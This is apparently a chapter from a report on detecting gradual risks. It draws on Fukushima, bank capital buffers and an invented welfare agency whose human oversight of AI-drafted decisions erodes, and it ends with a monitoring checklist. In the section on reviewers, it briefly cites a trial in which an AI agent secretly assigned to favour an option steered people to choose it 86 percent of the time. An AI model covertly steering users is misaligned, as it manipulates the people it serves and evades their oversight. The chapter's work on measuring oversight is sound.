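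The chapter dates from late 2020, too early to judge which country's policy was better in the long run. It does show that a named owner, legal powers and a written plan are not enough to produce a prompt response.

### The wave at Fukushima

Engineers' estimates of the tsunami danger at a site can change a lot, even though the danger itself changes little from year to year. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the highest estimate rose almost fivefold before a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011. The figures in the table come from the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident.

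| | Wave height | Basis | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 m | Height observed at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | Designed the plant for this level |
| Estimate of 2009 | 6.1 m | Newer data on tides and the sea floor | Raised the motors of some cooling pumps |
| Trial calculations, 2007–2009 | About 15 m | A magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | Asked for further study |
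| Actual wave, 2011 | 14–15 m | | |

The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had based its official reassessments on a 2002 method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The method assumed that no earthquake off Fukushima would cause a tsunami, because none was on record. In the same year, a government research body proposed a model that allowed for such an earthquake. TEPCO used this model for the calculation that gave 15 metres.

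A wave that high would flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), agreed that the result needed more study, and the power companies asked the engineering society to review the models. The review was still under way when the tsunami came. TEPCO had taken no interim measures in response to the new figure, and NISA hadn't told it to.

Asking for a review was defensible. A sea wall against a 15-metre wave would have been a large investment to base on one disputed model. But some smaller measures would have been worth taking even if the model had only a modest chance of being right. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators kept running. It was in a building on higher ground and supplied power to Unit 6. Two others seem to have survived the flood but were useless because their electrical equipment was in a basement that filled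 with water. Moving or sealing that equipment would presumably have cost far less than a wall.

NAIIC, a commission set up by the Japanese parliament, judged the inaction more harshly in 2012 and called the accident "manmade". It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interfere with its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had told operators that they didn't need to consider a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification.

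TEPCO responded better to damage it could see than to the 15-metre wave, which existed only in a calculation. After an earthquake struck another of its plants in 2007, it built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima, which opened in July 2010. Floods at nuclear plants in France in 1999 and India in 2004 could also have served as warnings, but they had happened to other companies.

### A rule for bank credit

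Bank regulators have tried to decide in advance how to respond to a risk that builds slowly. Before many banking crises, lending grows faster than the economy for years while most of the loans look sound. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses. Regulators are supposed to require more of it while credit is building up and less when trouble comes, so that banks can take losses and keep lending.

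The committee's guide to setting the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap:

gap = credit to households and businesses, as a percentage of GDP − long-run trend of that percentage

If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide gives a buffer of zero. At 10 points or more it gives the maximum, 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). Between the two marks the buffer rises in a straight line:

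buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2)/8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25 percent. Banks normally have up to a year to meet an increase, so the committee wanted the gap to reach the lower mark at least two or three years before a crisis. Reductions take effect immediately.

The gap has a fairly good record. Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, compared many indicators in 2011 and found it the best single guide to the build-up before past banking crises. But it was a poor guide to when regulators should release the buffer, because it falls slowly after a crisis begins. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because banking crises are rare and many of those in the data came at about the same time, in 2007 and 2008. The committee also chose its two marks by looking at past crises, so those crises aren't an independent test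 of them.

Other economists doubted that the rule would work. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the US Federal Reserve found that later data changed the estimated trend so much that revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Defenders reply that a warning needs to be useful when it is given, even if the estimate later changes. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina pointed out that the gap often stays high when growth is already weak, so a regulator who followed it mechanically could tighten the rules in a downturn.

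### A trend that absorbs the boom

The more basic problem is that the trend is an adaptive baseline. The committee's method estimates it with a slow-moving statistical filter that uses only the data available at the time. A moving average lags a steady rise by a constant amount, but this filter gradually adjusts to the slope as well, so the gap eventually shrinks while the boom continues.

Suppose credit has been level relative to GDP for decades and then rises by 3 percentage points every year. With the filter's standard setting, the guide would develop roughly like this:

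| Years since the boom began | Total rise in credit-to-GDP | Gap | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% |
| 7 | 21 points | 8.4 points | 2.0% |
| 15 | 45 points | 4.8 points | 0.9% |
| 20 | 60 points | 2.1 points | 0.04% |

After 20 years the guide would recommend almost no buffer, although credit had grown by 60 percent of GDP. If credit then stayed level relative to GDP for seven years, the gap would fall to about −8 points, and a new boom would have to close that gap before the guide's recommendation rose. Measured against a fixed reference, the rise would be the full 60 points, but that would include any healthy growth, such as when more people in a poor country get bank accounts and mortgages.

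The committee expected regulators to use their judgement, with the gap as a guide, so national authorities may set a different buffer. The Federal Reserve adopted a framework for the buffer in 2016 and left it at zero for the rest of the decade. The Bank of England instead decided to keep a buffer in ordinary times, without waiting for the gap to signal danger. This costs something every year, but it provides a reserve against crises that the indicator misses. The British buffer stood at 1 percent when the pandemic arrived in March 2020, and the Bank cut it to zero at once.

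### Who has to act, and when

The stock market's circuit breaker acts automatically because a plunge leaves no time for discussion. A slow hazard usually leaves time for judgement, and its indicators are often too ambiguous for a fully automatic response. But if a trigger is only advisory, people may not act on it when they should. The Dutch and Swedish experts declared a disease dangerous and then did little for weeks.

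A compromise is to set a default response that takes effect unless a named person overrides it in writing. European Union law does part of this for banks. Every quarter, the authority that sets each country's buffer must publish the gap, the buffer the guide implies and the reasons for its decision, even if it decides to do nothing. An organisation that uses AI could agree that if reviewers' catch rate for planted errors falls ten percentage points below its fixed reference, it will hand over no more decisions to AI until the owner of the warning publishes a reason to continue.

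The owner needs the authority to stop a project and, unlike NISA, shouldn't belong to the department that benefits from it. Agreeing on the response beforehand also makes the owner's job easier, because the owner can follow a rule that everyone accepted years ago without accusing a colleague of neglect or announcing a crisis.

False alarms are unavoidable, and when the danger is rare there will be many of them. Suppose a harmful drift is under way in 10 percent of years, and an indicator gives a warning in 70 percent of those years and 15 percent of the others. In 1,000 years it would give 70 true warnings and 135 false ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be real. A response is still worth taking if

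probability that the warning is real × harm the response would prevent > cost of the response

If a warning has a one-in-three chance of being real, a response is justified only when the harm it would prevent is more than three times the burden it imposes. Checking the data will almost always meet that condition. Pausing new delegation often will, because a false alarm only delays a project. Returning thousands of decisions to people may not, unless other evidence raises the probability. This supports graded responses, which become more disruptive as the evidence gets stronger.

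Officials can also get stuck on the cheapest step. At Fukushima that step was further study, and no deadline forced TEPCO to go further. Each step should therefore have an end date, after which the next one takes effect unless the study has shown the warning was false. The probability in the formula is also a guess, and people who dislike the response will tend to guess low, so it is better to agree on the probability before anyone knows which project it will affect.

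### Can people still take the work back?

Most responses to a loss of human influence involve giving decisions back to people who can make them without the AI system.

A fallback can depend on the thing that has failed, as happened at Fukushima. The tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems and to the instruments operators used to monitor the reactors. The operators had no procedure for losing all power. At Unit 1, they first tried to restart an emergency cooling system about three hours later, and according to the IAEA they were not fully trained in how its valves behaved under those conditions. Fire engines could pump water into a reactor only if its pressure was below 8 bar, but the pressure in Unit 1 was still close to 70 bar that evening.

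An organisation that relies on AI could have similar trouble. Its managers might use one model to summarise the monitoring reports, compare the options and draft the plan for doing without that same model. Its staff might know the work but be unable to find a file without an AI search tool. Asking people is unlikely to reveal all of these dependencies, so the organisation has to switch the system off for some of the work and see what happens.

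It also needs to know how long a full return would take. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a week and one trained person can settle 40, so it would need 250 people to do without its software. If every trained person can train one newcomer in three months, the number of trained staff doubles every quarter, and

months needed = 3 × log₂(250 / trained staff remaining)

Getting back to 250 trained people takes a little over nine months if 30 are left and 17 months if five are left. If none are left, nobody can train the others. Each time the remaining staff halves, recovery takes three months longer. The real delay would be longer still, because the trainers would also have to settle claims. The response time therefore grows as more work is delegated, so an estimate made at the start will later be too short.

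A small exercise can test skill but not capacity. Five people could settle a random 2 percent of the claims without the software, which would show that they still knew how. It wouldn't show that the insurer could handle the other 98 percent, just as tracing a few patients had not shown that the Dutch health offices could trace thousands. The insurer could run the small exercise every few months and occasionally have staff settle all the claims in one region for a week. During each exercise, it should switch off every tool that depends on the same model or supplier, and compare speed and errors with a record from before the handover. Some customers will wait longer, so urgent claims should be exempt.

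A failed exercise should trigger a response even if every other indicator looks normal. The insurer could stop handing over more work until it has retrained enough people. Keeping trained people in reserve looks wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong, as extra capital does to a bank, so a rule could set a minimum number of trained staff in ordinary times. The Bank of England similarly keeps a capital buffer in place without waiting for a warning sign.

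Tests by single organisations can still make a whole industry look safer than it is. Ten insurers might each plan to rehire the same retired claims handlers, which could work if only one insurer needed them. If all ten used the same model and had to withdraw it in the same week, most of the plans would fail. A regulator could discover this by collecting the plans and counting how many rely on the same people.

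## A worked example: an agency that hands its decisions to AI

The agency in this example and its numbers are invented. It decides claims for several welfare benefits, and an AI system drafts a growing share of the decisions. Every month, auditors draw 400 decisions at random and check whether a person's judgement determined the outcome. They count a decision as human if the file shows that an official with the authority to decide either way examined the evidence and gave reasons. This test resembles one in guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the ICO's test as requiring that the person have real authority, understand the basis of the automated output and be able to override it.

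The true share starts at 60 percent and falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, which is less than one file in the monthly sample of 400. Chance alone moves a month's figure by about √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or 2.45 percentage points. The agency believes that if the share fell below 40 percent, it would have too few experienced staff to take the work back.

Real agencies may move faster. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, has automated about 20 percent of its decisions and is buying a system that will automate about 80 percent, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a repost of Finnish news in plain language. In *Background, solutions and data security of the Eepos programme*, Kela says it expects the work to last into the 2030s and lists shrinking budgets and a shortage of qualified staff among its reasons. Spread over ten years, the increase would average half a percentage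 point a month. Kela is comparable to the example only in speed, because it uses no machine learning for its automated decisions.

### The same decline under each safeguard

| Safeguard | When it acts | True share by then |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at 40 percent | Month 100 | 40% |
| Alarm against the last three months | Almost never | – |
| Rate limit of 3 points a year | Never | – |
| Slope test against the fixed reference | About month 19 | 56% |
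| Review every two years | Month 24 at the latest | 55% |
| Budget of 6 points in total | Month 30 | 54% |

The 40 percent floor would trigger action too late to be much use. The agency needs two years to hire and train staff, so even at the present pace the share would fall to 35 percent before anything improved. The worst decline the agency considers credible is 5 points a year. To leave two years before the share fell to 40 percent at that pace, the alarm would have to be set at 50 percent, which the share reaches in month 50. In about half of all such histories, one audit would fall below 40 percent by month 85, but managers could reasonably attribute that to chance.

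The three-month alarm compares each audit with an average that is two months old, so the decline produces a gap of 0.4 points. The alarm goes off only at a gap of about 8.5 points (3 × 2.45 × √(4/3)), because both the new figure and the average contain random error. Without any decline, chance would set off a downward alarm about once in 62 years, and the decline raises that to about once in 39 years.

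The slope test, with its threshold at *b* = 7, takes about 19 months to detect the decline, according to the first-order formula of Cao and colleagues. By then the share has fallen by nearly 4 points. The 19-month figure assumes that the agency knows the starting level exactly and has guessed the slope correctly. If it estimated the starting level from 12 monthly audits, the delay grows to about 23 months. An agency without a statistician could compare each month with the original 60 percent and raise an alarm at a difference of three standard deviations. This method would more likely than not catch the decline by month 22.

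The 6-point budget runs out in month 30, whether or not anyone has established a trend. A single audit is too noisy to show this, so the agency might average the last six and stop handing over work when that average falls to 54 percent, around month 33. Stopping helps only if new handovers are causing the decline. If officials are instead giving less thought to the cases they already have, somebody has to find out why.

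At the worst credible pace of 5 points a year, the 20-point margin would last four years. A response takes two years, so the review interval is two years (20/5 − 2 = 2). At the review in month 24, 15 points of margin would remain, so the next review would be due a year later (15/5 − 2 = 1).

These figures all describe the agency as a whole. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warn that a company's average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. Suppose the agency's entire decline comes from one benefit that makes up a tenth of the caseload. Its share falls by 2 points a month and reaches zero in month 30, just as the agency's overall budget runs out. A slope test on that benefit alone would have only 40 audits a month, but it would detect the decline in about nine months instead of 19, because the decline there is ten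 times as steep.

### Reviewers stop reading

Now suppose officials keep signing but read less and less. They copy the system's reasons into the file, so the audited share stays at 60 percent and no safeguard in the table triggers except the scheduled review. The agency also plants 50 errors a month, and the share that officials catch falls from 80 to 40 percent over three years. A slope test on the catch rate would detect the decline in about ten months, after a fall of 11 points.

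The catch rate can also be used to roughly correct the audit. If officials who read a file catch 80 percent of the errors and those who don't catch none, a catch rate of 40 percent means that half the files go unread. A person's judgement then determines about 30 percent of decisions, well below the floor, while the audit still shows 60 percent. The corrected share would have fallen below 40 percent in month 24. Even the corrected share may be too high, since people probably do better when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

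*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people reviewing code written by AI agents. Approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28 percent fewer comments. Some of this may be trust the agents had earned, but the paper argues that reduced effort is the better explanation, because reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting as closely. The agency's check on the system has weakened in either case, but the agency would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

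A reviewer of the scheme should ask how long officials keep each file open and where in the queue the errors are planted. When the ICO examined recruitment software, employers argued that their hiring managers were meaningfully involved, but the ICO often found signs that the managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. The agency's planted errors should therefore include wrong refusals in files that the system marks as routine.

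Asking officials whether they feel in control would reveal little about how much control they have. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Careful reading may not be enough either. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option 86 percent of the time when their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour it. A planted wrong date wouldn't reveal that kind of steering. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies, including having people reach their own judgement before they see the recommendation and requiring them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. The agency could have officials judge a random sample of cases before seeing the system's recommendations, then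 measure how often their conclusions differ from the system's.

### The agency redefines "determined"

In the original decline, the slope test raises its alarm a few months before month 24. In month 24, the agency starts to count any decision that an official could have stopped within ten days, which raises the reported share by 8 points, from about 55 to 63 percent. If the decline continues at the same pace, the reported share now uses up the budget in month 70 and reaches the floor in month 140. Under the old definition, the share in month 70 would have been 46 percent.

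The data would show a jump on a single date, with no matching change in staffing, overrides or the catch rate for planted errors. The two definitions would classify roughly 32 of the 400 files differently. A reviewer should ask to read those 32 files, and ask who proposed the change and whether the agency still publishes the old figure.

An agency may have a good reason to change its definition. In May 2026 the ICO was still clarifying what counts as a solely automated decision, and it noted that organisations were applying "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently (ICO, 2026). An agency can reasonably adopt a new definition in response to new guidance if it also continues the data series under the old definition.

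A published figure can also be accurate and still mislead. In September 2025 the US Social Security Administration reported that callers waited 7 minutes on average. Its inspector general checked the agency's figures and found them accurate (SSA OIG, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025). But the formula counts anyone who accepts the first callback offer as having waited zero minutes. On average, callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes, and those who chose a callback waited 62 minutes for it.

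The service had improved since the previous October, when the wait on the line was 51 minutes. But the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year, and it added and removed published measures as its leaders changed. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) notes that callback waits were among the figures the agency dropped.

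Narrow wording can have the same effect as a new formula. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, quotes the Department for Work and Pensions as saying that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, but an audit that recorded only who made the final decision would count all of these cases as decided by humans, although the model influences which claimants face a review. A reviewer should therefore check which choices the definition leaves out.

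### The delegation improves decisions

In the last variation the share falls as before, the definition stays the same, and the agency makes fewer mistakes. Senior officials decide the audited cases again without seeing the original result, and find that the error rate has dropped from 6 to 4 percent, or from 24 wrong decisions in 400 to 16. Results from two single months can easily differ by that much by chance, but a year of audits from each period would put the improvement beyond reasonable doubt.

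It could still have another cause, such as simpler claims or a better application form. A reviewer should ask for a trial that randomly assigns similar claims to the system or to an official.

The reviewer should also ask which mistakes the agency counts. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, describes US states using AI to flag problems in food-benefit cases. The national payment error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025, and most states with a rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to reduce errors. But the rate covers only overpayments and underpayments, so it misses people who give up after repeated requests for documents and receive nothing. The agency should also report wrongful refusals and abandoned claims.

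An agency can make better decisions without people giving up influence. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate. A caseworker who uses a chatbot this way still decides the case, so the audited share doesn't have to fall.

Ordinary human review can also catch errors that an AI system misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-benefit cases. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by also keeping ordinary review. The detection rates were assumed, so the result shows only that the combined approach is less affected by a weak AI system.

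If the improvement holds up, the agency has a good case for delegating more. Raising the budget from 6 to 10 points would let the share fall to 50 percent, but a two-year response would then leave no time between reviews. If the agency kept enough trained staff in reserve to respond within one year, yearly reviews would be safe again (10/5 − 1 = 1). It would have to weigh the cost of that reserve against the errors it avoids. Its reports should keep comparing the share with the original 60 percent.

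### A checklist for an existing scheme

A question that nobody can answer points to a gap in the monitoring.

1. Would the indicators move if people lost influence while the use of AI stayed the same?
2. Did someone record the starting level, the definitions and a sample of files before the handover, and do reports still show the total change since then?
3. How long would the scheme take to detect the slowest decline that matters, and how far would the measure have fallen by then?
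4. Does each type of case have its own figures?
5. Do reviewers catch planted errors, and does someone outside their department plant them?
6. Do reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to disagree? *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep only the appearance of control, and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.
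7. What limits the total change, and who can raise that limit?
8. Does the review interval follow from the margin, the fastest credible decline and the time needed to respond?
9. Who has to act on a warning, by what date, and what happens if they do nothing? *Beyond accuracy* (2026) advises public bodies to record who justifies the assessment of an AI system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.
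10. When did staff last do the work without the AI system, and how much of the caseload did they handle?
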